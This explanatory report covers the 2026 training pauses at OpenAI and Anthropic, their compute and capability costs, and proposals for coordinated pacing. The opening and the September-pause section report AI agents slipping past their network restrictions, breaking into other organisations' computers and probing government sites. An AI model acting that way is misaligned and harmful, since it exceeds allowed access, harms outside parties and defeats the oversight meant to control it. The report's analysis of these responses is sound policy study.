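In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training repeatedly got around their restrictions, and some broke into other organisations' computers. In response, OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately.

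On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI used them to check its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended.

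The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI did not say when the hold began, but said it had lasted longer than the two-week pause. The hold affected future versions of Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release. On 1 September the company was still holding back some small experimental runs.

These measures cost OpenAI more than waiting time. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. If that work took up 30 of every 100 chips, monitoring would take another six. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation for China, the loss of those chips would put a developer behind by

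log(100 ÷ 94) ÷ log(13) ≈ 0.024 years, or about nine days

The lag would stay at nine days as long as monitoring took the same share of chips.

OpenAI's safety framework was one cause of the pause. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, at which the framework required safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI then applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems. This is the first known case of a capability threshold interrupting a developer's work on a model. But OpenAI was also responding to the break-in, and might have tightened security without the threshold.

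Outsiders mostly had to take OpenAI's word for the pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release. This confirms that OpenAI told the administration about the delay, but not that any training run stopped.

OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in a training run on 20 September got past its network restrictions. The company stopped that run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further, but the company gave no date for this.

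The wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models. If it applies to the whole list, pre-training could continue, because a model does not need tools to learn to predict text. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* suggests the first reading. Under either reading, work on less capable models could continue.

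### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused training for several weeks on its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models train. This was a narrower step than stopping a whole training run, because Anthropic could still train on the other environments.

Anthropic took a larger step on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced that it would delay pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident, and would give Anthropic time to protect its model weights better and make its models behave more reliably. He would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

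IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The company postponed the general release of some other advanced models and limited its own use of one model while testing it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from teams that trained or ran its models, and was moving more than 100 others. If they stay there, the transfer could slow the company for longer than the six-week delay.

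Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help make later models more capable. Alignment and security research are exempt. The rule applies to internal use, which most measures from 2023 to 2025 barely addressed.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that outsiders cannot check when pre-training begins or whether the safety work is ready. The same article also provides the best support for Anthropic's account. Anthropic had already said in its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it was delaying the pre-training of a new model by more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this critic believed that Anthropic had delayed something.

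Anthropic also had reasons to publicise the delay. It had been listed on the stock market for only 11 days, and its shares rose 15.9% the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A major index was adding the shares that day, which forces some funds to buy them, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but there is no sign that they considered it expensive.

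| Case | What stopped | What continued | Length | Evidence besides the company's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks | A White House official confirmed only a planned release delay |
| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | More than two weeks, until 28 August | None known |
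| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and use with tools for the most capable models, with unclear scope | Work on less capable models | Until OpenAI had fixed and tested its controls | None known |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Other training | Several weeks | None known |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next frontier model | Smaller research projects and some product launches | At least six weeks | The prospectus filed in October |

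### Comparison with 2023 to 2025

From 2023 to 2025, developers promised to stop training but reported no stops. The best-documented delays were to releases, such as OpenAI's three-week postponement of gpt-oss. In 2026, after the best-known pledge was withdrawn, developers reported pauses in training itself. Nine months after removing its pledge, Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for a model.

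The comparison does not prove that the pledges were useless. Before 2026, models were less capable and mostly below the thresholds, so the frameworks gave companies little reason to stop. The 2026 pauses also followed visible failures of control, which give a company a stronger reason to act than a test result it can dispute. OpenAI's treatment of Astra suggests that a framework can matter once a model approaches the framework's highest threshold. None of the companies cited a law as the reason for its pause.

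Release delays remained longer than training delays. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic lost customers as a result, but it could use the model before the public could.

### Six weeks on the capability index

If all frontier development stopped for six weeks while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was rising by 14 points a year, the frontier would end up lower by

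14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points

A two-week stop would mean a loss of about 0.5 points. Even in the summer of 2025, a delay to all leading developers had to last about ten weeks to be noticeable, so a real six-week stop by all of them could go unnoticed.

The real pauses affected only part of one company's work at a time. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, after the two-week pause, and scored within a point of the trend, which is compatible with either no loss or a loss of half a point. Anthropic's delay cannot affect the index until the company releases the delayed model, which it had not started pre-training by the end of November. The model may arrive less than six weeks late if the experiments that continue in the meantime make its training more efficient.

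How much the frontier loses when only one company stops depends on that company's lead. In a simple model with two companies improving at the same speed,

loss at the frontier = growth rate × the shorter of the stop and the leader's lead

If the leader is three months ahead and stops for six weeks, it stays in front, and the frontier loses the full 1.6 points. If it is only one month ahead, its rival overtakes it during the stop, and the frontier loses only 14 × 1/12 ≈ 1.2 points. A company that is not in the lead can stop without affecting the frontier. If a rule makes both companies stop for six weeks, the frontier loses 1.6 points whatever the gap between them, and their order stays the same.

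This model assumes that the rival's speed stays the same, but the rival might speed up by hiring the leader's researchers or winning its customers, or slow down because it has fewer new ideas and models to copy. The model still shows that Anthropic's appendix commits the company to giving up at most its lead, because it will delay only while that lead is significant. The closer its rivals are, the less such a delay can slow the frontier.

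### Calls for coordinated pacing

In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter arguing that industry, governments and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026).

Amodei went further in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes its three stages: independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support, and Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

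In the November essay, Amodei asked for laws letting regulators block training as well as release when the risks were unacceptable. He also wanted every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. He still opposed a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

If a company trained a new model every six months, and each made research 20% faster than the one before, a 90-day waiting period would give researchers the faster model for only about half the time. Their average speed would be 1.1 times that of the older model instead of 1.2. If capabilities rise in proportion to research speed, growth would fall from 14 points a year to about 12.8. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would reduce growth by only about 0.2 points a year. Unlike the loss from a single six-week delay, these losses would build up for as long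 as the rule applied. They would be larger if each new model sped up research by more than 20%.

The usual objection to a pause is that a company or country that slows down lets its rivals gain. WPXI reports Amodei as saying that American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. On those figures, the objection is much stronger against a long pause by one American company than against a short pause by all the American companies.

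OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work without waiting for other companies. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Altman as saying in August that the field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic had argued in February that pausing alone could make the world less safe, but in the autumn it delayed its next model alone. The two positions are compatible if a company is willing to lose some weeks of its lead but not all of it.

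Requiring every developer to pause would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, but only if each could trust that the others had stopped. The proposed evaluators could check dates and training records that outsiders never see. However, Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets.
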